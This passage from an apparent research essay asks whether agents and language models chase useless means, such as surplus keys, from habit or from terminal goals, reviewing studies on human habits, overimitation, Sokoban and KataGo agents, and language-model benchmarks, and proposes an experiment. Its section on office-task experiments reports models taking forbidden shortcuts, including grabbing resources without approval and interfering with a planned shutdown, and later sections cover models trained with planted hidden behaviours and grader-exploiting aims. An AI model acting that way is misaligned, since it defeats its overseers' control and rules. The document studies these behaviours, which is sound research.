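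Many people either stopped playing for the worthless coins or played for both colours of coin equally often. Gillan and colleagues measured each person's adjustment as the number of plays for valuable coins minus the number for worthless ones. People whose earlier choices showed stronger signs of planning adjusted more, by about 1.3 plays for each standard deviation in planning (P = 0.004). How strongly people had relied on past rewards did not predict their adjustment.

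The second experiment, with 95 new participants, used a single game in which one choice usually led to gold and the other to silver. Participants had to choose, so the researchers measured how often they switched from the worthless coin to the valuable one, and found that the stronger planners switched more often.

These results don't show that planning prevents habits from forming, despite the paper's title. Strong planners might have the same habits as other people but override them more often, as Hardwick and colleagues' participants did when they had enough time. Gillan and colleagues acknowledge that outcome devaluation cannot distinguish a strong habit from weak planning.

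The researchers also compared people without changing how well anyone planned. Stronger planners might have paid more attention or understood the instructions better. The link between planning and adjustment remained after Gillan and colleagues accounted for how many times each person failed a quiz on the instructions, but some other difference between the participants could still explain the link.

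One part of the first experiment comes close to testing for a terminal goal. After one container filled up, participants saw ten gold and ten silver coins and had four seconds to click on as many as they liked. On average, they took 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones. Gillan and colleagues included this test to check that people understood which coins had become worthless. The result also makes it less likely that those who kept playing for worthless coins had come to want them for their own sake.

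This is only weak evidence, because people had time to collect only about six coins and the screen showed ten valuable ones. Someone who liked both colours would have had good reason to take the valuable coins first. A display with only worthless coins would have been more informative.

### Planning from childhood to adulthood

Planning also improves as people grow up. Decker, Otto and colleagues (2016), in *From Creatures of Habit to Goal-Directed Learners*, gave children, adolescents and adults a similar game. All three age groups tended to repeat choices that had earned rewards. Children showed no sign of planning, adolescents showed some, and adults showed more.

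Later studies suggest that children can plan after all. In *Computational and behavioral markers of model-based decision making*, children planned more as they got older but, unlike the adults in the study, didn't adapt how much they planned to how useful planning was. *Neurocognitive basis of model-based decision making and its metacontrol in childhood* (2023) reports similar results in a second sample of children. Their planning increased modestly with age (a correlation of 0.25), but unlike the adults in the experiment by Kool et al., they did not plan more when the stakes were higher. Children therefore seem to become able to plan before they learn when it is worth the effort.

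Petrie, Parr and colleagues (2025), in *Maturation of striatal dopamine supports the development of habitual behavior through adolescence*, combined two studies that followed 217 people aged 10 to 32. As people got older, they planned more, but they also became more likely to repeat their previous choice regardless of whether it had earned a reward. Petrie and colleagues count this repetition as a habit. By this measure, adults were more habitual than adolescents, which suggests that planning may not weaken habits in general.

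This definition of habit is close to the one in *Habits without Values*, where repetition alone strengthens an action. In Gillan and colleagues' second experiment, the people who adjusted best when coins became worthless were also more likely to repeat their choices regardless of reward. Better planners therefore look more habitual when researchers count repeated choices, even though they look less habitual when researchers devalue an outcome.

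Repetition may sometimes come from planning rather than habit. If the odds in a game change slowly, a good planner who has found the better option has a reason to stick with it, even after an unlucky round. In Petrie and colleagues' data, planning and repetition were correlated at 0.6 or higher, so the two measures may partly reflect the same thing, such as how consistently a person plays.

Their brain scans give some reason to distinguish repeating choices from planning. The researchers measured iron in the putamen, a region that other studies have linked to habits, as an indirect sign of dopamine activity. At a given age, people who repeated their choices more had more iron there (P = 0.01), while those who planned more had less (P = 0.04). These associations are fairly weak and don't show that a person's habits fade as their planning improves.

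Age is a poor measure of planning ability because adults also have more experience than children, more practice at concentrating, and different interests. Comparing adults with children is more like comparing two models with different weights than giving one model longer to think.

### Useless steps that adults copy more than children

In some experiments, people perform more useless steps as they grow up. Psychologists call it *overimitation* when someone copies parts of a demonstration that do nothing to achieve the result. *The direct perception hypothesis* mentions a three-year-old who twisted a functionless pin 161 times after watching a demonstration.

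Chimpanzees don't seem to copy useless steps as children do. Horner and Whiten drew attention to this difference in 2005, and *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* describes it in strong terms, saying that children faithfully copy even steps plainly irrelevant to success, while chimpanzees leave them out. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* adds that orangutans also leave them out, and that human adults copy them more faithfully than preschool children do.

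A child who copies a step soon after first seeing it can hardly have a habit of doing that step. The child might have a general habit of copying people, but researchers have mostly debated two other explanations.

The first is that children misunderstand what causes what. In 2007, Lyons and colleagues proposed that when children watch an adult do something deliberately, they automatically treat each action as necessary. A milder version is that children copy everything at first and leave out the useless parts as they gain experience.

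Some evidence supports this explanation. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (2021) discusses an earlier experiment in which a demonstrator got a reward out of a bottle by making a hook from a pipe cleaner. Children were less likely to copy a useless step when the demonstrator used a different object for it, circling the bottle with a string. Using the same tool for useful and useless steps may make it harder to tell which steps matter.

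*Social Learning in the Real-World* reports overimitation in children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment. It occurred without social interaction, so a wish to please the demonstrator is not a good explanation.

The second explanation is that children copy useless steps for social reasons. They may want to be like the demonstrator or belong to the group, or they may think this is how people are supposed to do the task. According to *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (2025), children copy differently depending on whether they are learning a practical skill or a social convention. That would be hard to explain if they believed that everything an adult does is necessary.

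*The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* describes a more direct test, which used familiar objects so that children would easily understand what each action did. Still, 62% of the children copied a useless step at least once, and older children did so more often. Children who copied a useless step gave it higher silliness ratings than children who left it out.

A child who copies a step she thinks is silly probably doesn't believe it is necessary. But the children gave their ratings after acting, so some may have realised that the step was silly only after trying it. False beliefs probably explain the cases where the mechanism is hard to understand or nobody is watching, and social motives probably explain those where children can see that the step does nothing.

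If the cause is a false belief, explaining the mechanism should stop the copying, just as a better world model stops an agent from fetching a key it wrongly expects to use. If the cause is social, the step has some value to the child. It may help her fit in, which makes it an instrumental goal, or she may value doing things the proper way for its own sake. Either way, a better planner would have no reason to stop. Comparing a more capable agent with a less capable one is therefore risky. An observer who knew only that adults perform more useless steps than preschool children might conclude that adults value the steps for their own sake, when they may just have learned more social conventions.

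### A puzzle-solving network that improves when it waits

Researchers can keep a program's weights fixed and change only how long it computes, which avoids the problems with comparing people of different ages. They have done this with a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

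Unlike Langosco and colleagues' agent, the Sokoban network is recurrent, meaning it carries some of its internal activity from one step to the next. It can therefore continue a computation while nothing on the screen changes. Researchers give it "thinking steps" by making it stand still at the start of a level.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a network of this kind played 1,000 levels harder than those it had trained on. It solved more of them when it had up to five thinking steps than when it had to move immediately, which confirmed what two earlier groups had found. "Model-free" means that the network learned without being given a search program or a model of the game's rules, so any planning it does must have developed in training.

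In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) looked for a plan inside such a network. They found internal activity that predicted the network's moves about 50 steps ahead and influenced which moves it made. The plan became longer and better over the first few steps of a level. They also extended the network to much larger puzzles than it had trained on.

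Extra computation therefore improves a hasty first plan without any new training. But these experiments measured how many levels the network solved, which is also what training rewarded. They didn't test whether the network would stop pursuing something that had become useless.

The network also sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level before it touches a box, which looks useless. Taufeeque and colleagues found that this "pacing" gives it extra time to compute, and that training rewards it for pacing. An experimenter who counted wasted moves would have classed the pacing as a bad habit. It might still be a habit, though a useful one, since the network could have learned to pace without representing why this helps. If the pacing depends on how much more computing time the network needs, the network should pace less when it has already had some thinking steps.

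A key collector that wandered off towards a spare key might, in principle, also be gaining time to compute.

### A Go program that searches and still loses

Search does much less to correct a weakness in KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. Like AlphaZero, KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs to beat KataGo. These programs won more than 97% of their games against it, even when it ran at settings that make it stronger than any human player.

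The attacking programs win by leading KataGo into positions where it makes serious blunders, although they don't play Go well themselves. The same strategy beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts can learn it and use it without a computer's help. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on a tiny detail that only another program could exploit.

One possible explanation is that KataGo's network misjudges a whole family of related positions. Search is good at correcting random errors. If the network evaluates 100 positions with independent random errors of about 0.2, the errors mostly cancel out and the average is off by only about 0.02. But if the network rates all 100 positions 0.3 too high, the average is also 0.3 too high. Looking at more positions of the same kind doesn't help unless the search goes far enough to find the disaster itself.

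A key collector with a cached value for keys has the same problem, but its planner can search to the end of the episode in a small maze. Go games are usually far too long to search to the end.

Wang and colleagues also report that the weakness remained in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. Similarly, in the maze experiments, adding a small number of key-rich mazes to training did not stop the agent from collecting surplus keys.

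KataGo searches well enough to beat any human in ordinary play and still makes these blunders, but nobody would conclude that it wants to lose its stones. A key collector that keeps fetching useless keys after a large increase in search may likewise be relying on a bad estimate that the search never gets far enough to correct.

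## Language models with more scale, more reasoning or more tools

The language-model experiment most like the surplus-key experiment uses a maze that contains a key but no door. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a downloadable model with about 20 billion weights. It picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. They didn't vary the model's size, reasoning or tools in this test, so evidence about those has to come from other experiments, most of which don't involve keys.

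### A key in a maze without doors

The model received the whole maze as a grid of characters, with instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It chose one step at a time. When a door blocked the way, it always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. In the maze without a door, 97.2% of its moves were optimal.

Of the few moves that were not optimal, 75% went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues don't report how many would have done so by chance, which could explain many of them. For example, if the agent is in a corridor with the goal ahead and the key behind, the only wrong move that changes its position is a step towards the key.

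The prompt may also have misled the model into believing that it needed the key. The prompt explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must have the key before it can open a door, even though this maze had no door. The model might also have had a habit of fetching keys, or valued keys for their own sake.

Another maze had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. A model with no preference might do so about half the time. But to tell whether the key affected the choice, we would need to know how often the model took the same route with the key removed, which the paper doesn't report.

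This maze resembles the earlier thought experiment with two routes to a gate that confiscates keys. Reaching the goal ends the run, so a key in the inventory can't be useful afterwards. Choosing the key's route also has no disadvantage, so even a very weak preference could show up. But the model didn't have to plan each route to the end before it moved, so an action habit could have produced the same result as a terminal goal.

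Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys usually mean progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrides the task in the prompt. Their conjecture is a plausible version of the habit reading.

They ran the model at its "low" reasoning setting because, with more reasoning, it failed to finish thinking about large, dense mazes within 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They tried the "high" setting only in a different maze, with no keys and most squares hidden at first. The model still retraced its steps and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same mistakes.

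More reasoning may not mean deeper planning. In mazes without keys, the researchers trained small networks, called probes, to predict the model's coming moves from its internal activity. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% before. For sequences of five or more moves, predictions were more accurate when they used activity from before the reasoning. Reasoning seems to have focused the model on its next step. However, the probes only show what information the activity contains, and the model may not use all of it.

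### Larger models and the familiar diagnosis

Other researchers have given models questions that look familiar but have an unfamiliar answer. A model that gives the familiar answer anyway is a little like an agent that fetches a key after the chests have gone. These experiments test habits of response, not whether the model wants anything, because they give it no chance to make an extra effort to bring about an outcome.

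In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 5,383 pairs of medical cases covering 49 diseases. The first case in each pair describes a typical patient. The second keeps most of the description but changes the symptoms that decide between two similar diseases, so the correct diagnosis changes. Four doctors checked 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96% of them, so faulty cases probably explain few of the failures.

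The main measure, the *trap rate*, is the share of pairs in which a model gave the altered patient the same diagnosis as the typical patient, counting only pairs where it diagnosed the typical patient correctly. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the share of these pairs in which the model diagnosed the altered patient correctly. In the remaining pairs, it named another disease.

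| Model | Typical patient correct | Trap rate | Altered patient also correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 44.1% | 54.2% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 43.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.5% | 43.3% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 20.5% |

Chen and colleagues find no meaningful correlation between model size and resistance to the trap. They argue that scaling can even make the problem worse, because larger models learn typical cases so well that they become overconfident in their first impression.

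The evidence for this is thin. Their table gives no sizes for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5, so those models can't tell us much about size. The three Qwen3 models, whose names give their sizes in billions of weights, are a better comparison. The trap rate fell by about 11 percentage points between the smallest and the middle one, then stayed level. (The largest uses only about 22 billion of its weights at a time, so it may be less of a step up than its name suggests.)

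GPT-5 also wrongly gave the familiar diagnosis more often than Qwen3-32B (the trap rate), but it diagnosed the altered patient correctly about as often (the last column), because it named fewer unrelated diseases. Of the more accurate models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro did clearly worse on both measures.

The mistakes look like habit. In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5 completely ignored the deciding symptom. An action prior has a similar effect on a search. In other errors, GPT-5 acknowledged the symptom but either analysed it too little or argued for the familiar diagnosis anyway.

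The Qwen3 results suggest that scale alone doesn't reliably remove this kind of habit. But the models have different weights, so a larger one may plan better and also have a stronger habit.

### Riddles without the trick

In a similar experiment, *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 30 pairs of questions, asking each question ten times. Each pair had a riddle and an altered version that needs no trick to answer. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The well-known solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to solve.

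The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. All nine did worse on the altered versions. In 90.8% of their errors, they had looked for a clever interpretation where a literal one would do. A hundred adults who each answered six of the questions did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the real ones (50.5%).

Taking the trick out of a riddle is much like disconnecting the lever from the food, because the clever answer that used to earn approval now earns nothing. The researchers also roughly measured how much "practice" each model had had by giving it the first 40% of a real riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly (odds ratio 0.76). More practice had a similar effect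 on Adams's rats.

This is the best evidence in these studies for the habit reading because it links the mistakes to what the model had stored, though the link is only a correlation. Some of the mistakes may also have come from a model assuming that the person asking had misremembered the riddle, since it is odd to ask how a man could arrive on Friday and leave three days later on Monday. But people saw the same odd wording and mostly answered it literally.

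Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models used a thinking mode, and the prompt asked for only a one-sentence explanation. The experiment therefore shows that the habit exists, but not how longer reasoning would affect it. It also does not isolate the effect of size, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, which adjusted far better than the other models, differs from them in much more than size.

### When more reasoning brings the habit back

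Some models can answer with reasoning switched on or off while their weights stay the same, so researchers can use them to test the prediction that more computation weakens a habit. The results don't support that prediction very well.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered 84 mathematics problems and wrote 80 puzzles based on ten familiar ideas, so that the usual solution no longer worked. One puzzle resembles Fibonacci's problem about breeding rabbits, except that the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. Qwen3-32B answered correctly without reasoning, but with reasoning it treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the Fibonacci sequence.

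The table gives accuracy only for answers in which the model's early reasoning showed that it had understood the changed condition, as judged by another language model. The mathematics columns cover 34 problems adapted from the AIME, an American school competition.

| Model | Puzzles, reasoning off | Puzzles, reasoning on | Mathematics, reasoning off | Mathematics, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
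| Qwen3-32B | 74.3% | 38.3% | 45.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.2% | 38.5% | 46.2% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1% | 69.4% | 58.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.0% | 65.9% | 57.8% | 57.0% |

Reasoning roughly halved the two Qwen3 models' accuracy on the puzzles, lowered Claude's by 14 points and made almost no difference to Gemini's. Ordinary accuracy, which counts every answer, shows much the same pattern, falling from 67.7% to 37.2% for Qwen3-32B.

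Switching reasoning on adds computation, but it may also bring in habits that belong only to that mode, because developers train such a model to behave differently in each mode even though the weights are the same. Jang and colleagues largely avoided this problem in another test by keeping Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode and forcing it to answer once it had written a certain number of tokens.

| Limit on reasoning | Altered AIME problems | Original AIME problems |
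|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 53.7% | 31.1% |
| 6,000 tokens | 44.1% | 52.2% |
| 10,000 tokens | 39.8% | 57.6% |
| No forced stop | 33.3% | 75.4% |

As the model reasoned longer, it did better on the original problems and worse on the altered ones. The margins of error are about 6 to 8 points, so neighbouring rows may not really differ, but the top and bottom rows differ by too much to dismiss.

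In the plan-until-habit formula, each extra step of planning adds a new fact about what will happen. A language model's reasoning has no such outside source of facts. The same network that stored the habit generates each step, so a longer chain has more steps at which the habit can take over. The researchers measured this by comparing each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. In wrong answers, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the reasoning went on.

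False beliefs also contribute. The models sometimes decided that an unusual condition was a typing error. One puzzle included a statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but a model dismissed the statement as a mistake and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway. The researchers tried three hints telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no errors and that it should follow the instructions. Its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 33.3% to between 38% and 45%. Correcting the belief seems to have helped, but most answers were still wrong.

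Qwen3-32B's persistence with the Fibonacci sequence under longer reasoning could come from a stored routine, reinforced by suspicion of the question. This is a much simpler explanation than a terminal goal, which would mean that the model values the sequence for its own sake. Persistence under longer reasoning is therefore not a reliable mark of a terminal goal. The result is evidence against the idea that longer reasoning always weakens habits, but it doesn't support the presence of terminal goals.

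These models date from early 2025, and newer ones seem less affected. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested models on questions that invite a hasty answer, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 74.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%.

Even these small gains are uncertain. Tang describes ten runs of each of the 100 questions but gives a total of 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs. With 300 responses, a gain of 3 points is about nine answers, which chance alone could easily produce. The questions fall into 20 categories of five, and results vary widely by category. Reasoning raised Claude's score by 33.3 points on questions about what a speaker really means and lowered GPT-5.4's by 26.7 points on simple physics. If each category had only 15 responses,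 those changes amount to five answers and four answers, respectively.

Longer reasoning made the two Qwen3 models perform much worse but made little overall difference in GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The questions also differed, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from better models. None of these results shows the steady decline in habitual answers that a planner with exact rules would produce.

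### Consistent mistakes and inconsistent ones

All these tests plant a particular wrong answer and count how often the model gives it. Another approach is to ask whether a model's mistakes have any pattern at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether capable models fail by consistently aiming at the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They ran each model many times on the same question, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

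error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ between runs. The model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes average out.

Suppose an agent should collect no useless keys in a maze. If it collects three in every run, its average is three too many, so its squared bias is 9, its variance is 0 and its error-incoherence is 0. If it collects none in half the runs and six in the other half, its average and squared bias stay the same, but its variance is 9, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

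The agent that always collects three keys could do so out of consistent habit or because it values three keys for their own sake. Both produce pure bias, so low error-incoherence rules out erratic behaviour but can't distinguish a stable habit from a stable wrong goal.

A high value doesn't rule out either of them. If GPT-OSS-20B had the same 17% chance of picking up the useless key in every maze, its error-incoherence would be 0.83. This could happen if it had a weak habit that only sometimes overrode the task. If it always picked up the key in 17% of the mazes and never in the rest, the overall rate would be the same but the value would be 0. Arghal and colleagues don't break the 17% down by maze, so either pattern could be true.

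What the experimenter measures also matters. An agent with a firm goal may take a different route to it each time, so its actions are inconsistent while its results stay the same. Hägele and colleagues mostly measured results, such as answers to multiple-choice questions or which tests a piece of code passed.

They found that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also need more reasoning, so they then compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than usual for that question were much less consistent than shorter runs but about as accurate.

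But when they raised the reasoning budget, error-incoherence went down slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The two results are consistent if a model writes more when it has already made mistakes. A long run would then be a sign of those mistakes, while a larger budget would give the model more room to notice and correct them. The researchers also suspect that better correction explains the budget's effect. The budget result is more relevant for predicting what extra reasoning does, because the researchers changed the amount of reasoning themselves.

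Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, as expected, but left bias unchanged. If a model has a habit that appears in every answer, averaging 32 answers won't remove it. KataGo's blunders persisted for a similar reason.

The researchers compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights on a test of general knowledge. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

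Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at hard tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That may be right for tasks like theirs, where training rewarded what the developers wanted and the means that had been useful still were. An agent with surplus keys is in a different position, because collecting more keys used to help it and no longer does.

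They partly acknowledge this by separating two sources of bias, the gap between what the model does and what training rewarded, and the gap between what training rewarded and what the developers intended. They expect the first gap to shrink as models become more capable, and worry that the second would then dominate wherever developers reward the wrong thing.

A learned reward that treats instrumental states as good in themselves, as in the work of Marklund and colleagues, is an example of the second source. The surplus keys come from the first, because the agent collected them even though the reward for opening chests was correct. Greater capability may not stop this behavior, because an agent that collects too many keys in rare mazes loses almost no reward in training, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed in their theorem.

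### A diagnostic system that checks the alternatives

*MedEinst* also includes a comparison involving tools. Chen and colleagues built a system around Qwen3-32B that lists several possible diseases for each patient, searches medical databases for symptoms that would distinguish them, and checks what else the patient should have if each diagnosis were right. This works like a broader search because the model has to consider diagnoses it might otherwise overlook.

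On its own, Qwen3-32B had a trap rate of 43.5% and correctly diagnosed 40.3% of typical patients. With the checking procedure, its trap rate fell to 38.3% and its accuracy on typical patients rose to 55.5%. The researchers then added a store of worked examples and notes on each disease, built from training cases with corrections from GPT-5. The trap rate fell to 33.8%, and accuracy on typical patients rose to 69.5%.

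The improvement favours the habit reading, and an action prior in particular, since making the model look at more options made it favour the familiar one less. But the system combines search, extra reasoning and a fixed procedure, so it isn't clear how much database access contributed. The stored examples are closer to further training than to better planning. The model still fell for the trap in a third of the cases.

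Two other systems, in which several instances of Qwen3-32B discussed each case, helped little. Their trap rates were 40.3% and 41.7%, and they diagnosed fewer typical patients correctly than the model did alone. Instances that share a habit may simply confirm it when they discuss a case.

### Shortcuts when the official route closes

A model diagnosing a patient from a written description has no opportunity to acquire anything. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gives ten models that opportunity in seven simulated office tasks, with files, documents and software tools. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbid. The shortcuts include taking resources without approval and interfering with a planned shutdown. Like keys, resources and continued operation help with many different tasks.

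The researchers made eight versions of each task and ran every model three times on each, for 1,680 runs. They counted shortcuts by checking what had changed in the files and services, so the count doesn't depend on the model's explanation. Models took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%.

The largest effect came from blocking the official procedure, so that the model could finish the task only by using the forbidden shortcut. This raised the rate of shortcut use by 15.7 percentage points over the standard version, or 33 more runs, with 210 runs of each version. Telling the model that the task was critical had no comparable effect.

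This is a form of substitution of means, which is evidence for an instrumental goal. The models seem to have been trying to complete the task, and some took the forbidden route when the permitted one stopped working. As with the key-making bench, though, a terminal goal could produce the same behaviour. Runs where the permitted route stayed open are more informative, because the model didn't need a shortcut.

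Shortcuts were rare outside the blocked version, occurring in at most 53 of the other 1,470 runs (3.6%), since the blocked version accounts for at least 33 of the 86 cases. If these models strongly valued extra resources or staying switched on as ends in themselves, they should have taken more of their chances. A rule against the shortcut might have held them back in most versions, but the rules allowed it in two of the eight.

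Those two versions are the closest match to the two-by-two design with useful and useless keys. The permitted shortcut helps the model finish its task in one version but not in the other. A model that takes the shortcut even when it is useless could have a terminal goal or a habit of using whatever is available. The design can't distinguish between these explanations because it changes the shortcut's usefulness but not how much the model plans.

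A habit could also explain some of the effect of blocking the official route. Training on computer tasks may teach a model to try another way whenever a command fails. The model could then adopt "get this finished" as a habitually selected goal and plan flexibly to achieve it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues state that their label describes what a model did without attributing a cause.

The averages also obscure large differences between models and between tasks. Two Gemini models account for 66.3% of all the shortcuts, and three of the seven tasks account for 84.9%. A tendency concentrated in so few models and tasks is poor evidence about language models in general. All ten models also worked with the same kind of tools throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether giving a model more tools would make it pursue useless things more or less often.

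## An experiment that could tell the readings apart

The experiments on people, game-playing programs and language models each varied one or two of three things: how well the agent plans, whether the means is still useful, and how the agent can get it. A better experiment would vary all three in one agent with fixed weights. The design below is a proposal with invented probabilities and sample sizes.

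### Agents with known motives

Barnett's comparison of the trained agent with a hand-written key collector and a hand-written chest opener would show what the trained agent pursues, but not why. The experimenter therefore needs agents that collect keys for different, known reasons.

The experimenter first runs the whole test on three agents trained with known rewards, and then on the agent whose motive is unknown. The first earns reward for every key it picks up, whether or not the key opens anything. The second practises a fixed route through each maze and earns reward for repeating it exactly. The third earns reward only for opening chests, and trains in mazes with every mixture of keys and chests so that it learns to collect keys only when they will open something.

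Rewarding an agent for keys doesn't guarantee that it will want them. It may just learn a habit of walking to them, and the test is meant to distinguish that habit from wanting keys. So the experimenter also writes a simple program for each motive. The first plans to the end of the maze and adds 0.8 to a plan's score for every key. The second steps towards the nearest visible key and never plans. The third uses the same planner as the first but gives keys no value of their own. The programs' motives are known from their code, so a test that can't distinguish them is useless. The experimenter still needs the trained agents, whose motives are less certain, because they are more like the unknown agent.

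Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, show why this step matters. They wanted to measure how far a language model acts to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. They trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. Then they changed what each version believed about one party's coding preferences and checked whether its code changed.

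This method failed because each version responded about equally to all the parties. For example, after learning that EU law favoured a certain style, the version that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, so it adopted the style. The researchers could tell that the method was wrong only because they already knew what each version was aiming for.

They then taught the models that two parties wanted opposite things. On short programming tasks, this revealed the right target for all three versions. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version being weakly trained, which is plausible because it had also learned its role least well in their other checks.

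### Checking the known agents first

The known agents therefore need their own test. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of language models in which researchers planted hidden behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of these models against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than an ordinary model, by at least 20 percentage points even at the low end of the margin of error. Seven of the 13 passed.

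*How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that such a model should keep its general abilities. If training an agent to value keys also ruined its planning, the agent would be a poor guide to how a capable agent with the same goal behaves.

The reasoning would be circular if the experimenter kept only those key-rewarded agents that find new ways to get keys, then reported that agents with a terminal goal usually find new ways to get keys. To avoid this, the check and the main test should use different ways of getting keys. For example, the check could offer keys behind a sliding wall, and the main test could offer a tool that makes keys.

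Anthropic took a similar precaution in work described in a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog. Its researchers trained a model to exploit 51 known biases in the programs that score answers, but kept five out of training to test whether the model had learned the general aim. They found that the aim carried over less well with one training method than with another. An experimenter should therefore build the key-rewarded agents in several ways, because results from a single method may depend more on that method than on the agents' motive.

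### Four changes with the weights fixed

Langosco and colleagues' network had no planner with adjustable depth, so the test needs other agents. One is a search program like AlphaZero, trained in mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests. The other is a language model that receives the mazes as text. The experimenter freezes both agents' weights and clears any notes between mazes.

Each maze has a copy without the key, so the experimenter can compare how often the agent crosses the key's square in the two versions. If the agent crosses it in 67 of 100 runs with the key and 50 of 100 without, the key accounts for about 17 of those 67 runs.

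The experimenter then changes four things, separately at first and later in combination.

**Planning depth.** The search program looks 5 steps ahead, 50 steps ahead or to the end of the maze, and the language model has to stop reasoning after 500, 2,000 or 8,000 tokens. Jang and colleagues showed with altered mathematics problems that longer reasoning isn't always better planning. Some mazes should therefore contain a useful key whose purpose only becomes clear several steps ahead. Extra reasoning counts as better planning only if the agent solves more of these mazes.

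To widen the search, the experimenter makes the search program simulate every available move at least 100 times at each position, so a low action prior can't keep it from considering a path that skips the key. The language model has to list several routes with their lengths before it moves. The prompt shouldn't single out the route that skips the key, because that would suggest the answer.

**Knowledge that the key is useless.** Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, outline an outcome devaluation test for AI agents. The experimenter either removes the outcome's reward in a separate phase without telling the agent, or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The agent gets no feedback during the test, as with the rats.

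For keys, the message could read, "This maze has no doors or chests. The key opens nothing, and the run ends at the goal." GPT-OSS-20B's prompt included no such message. The search program gets an exact copy of the maze's rules instead of a message. The experimenter then checks what each agent predicts will happen to the key. An agent that still predicts an open chest has a false belief.

Schulz and Scheuber use a similar check to separate two explanations of compulsive behaviour. If people keep working for worthless outcomes because their goal-directed control is weak, they should also know less about which action produces which outcome. If excessive habit is the cause, their knowledge should be intact, and switching off the pathway from cue to response should make them sensitive to the outcome again.

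Switching off a habit is easy in a hand-written agent but hard in a language model. Arghal and colleagues, who ran the GPT-OSS-20B experiment, also tried replacing some of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. They report in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that doing this in one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while doing it in every layer at once always did. They weren't looking for a key habit, but the result suggests that one might not be located in a single place.

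The experimenter blocks the usual route to the keys and provides a portable tool that takes three steps to make a key. The agent first sees the tool work in a maze where keys are useful, so it knows what the tool does. A second tool takes three steps to make a stone. If the agent makes as many stones as keys, it may just have a habit of trying tools.

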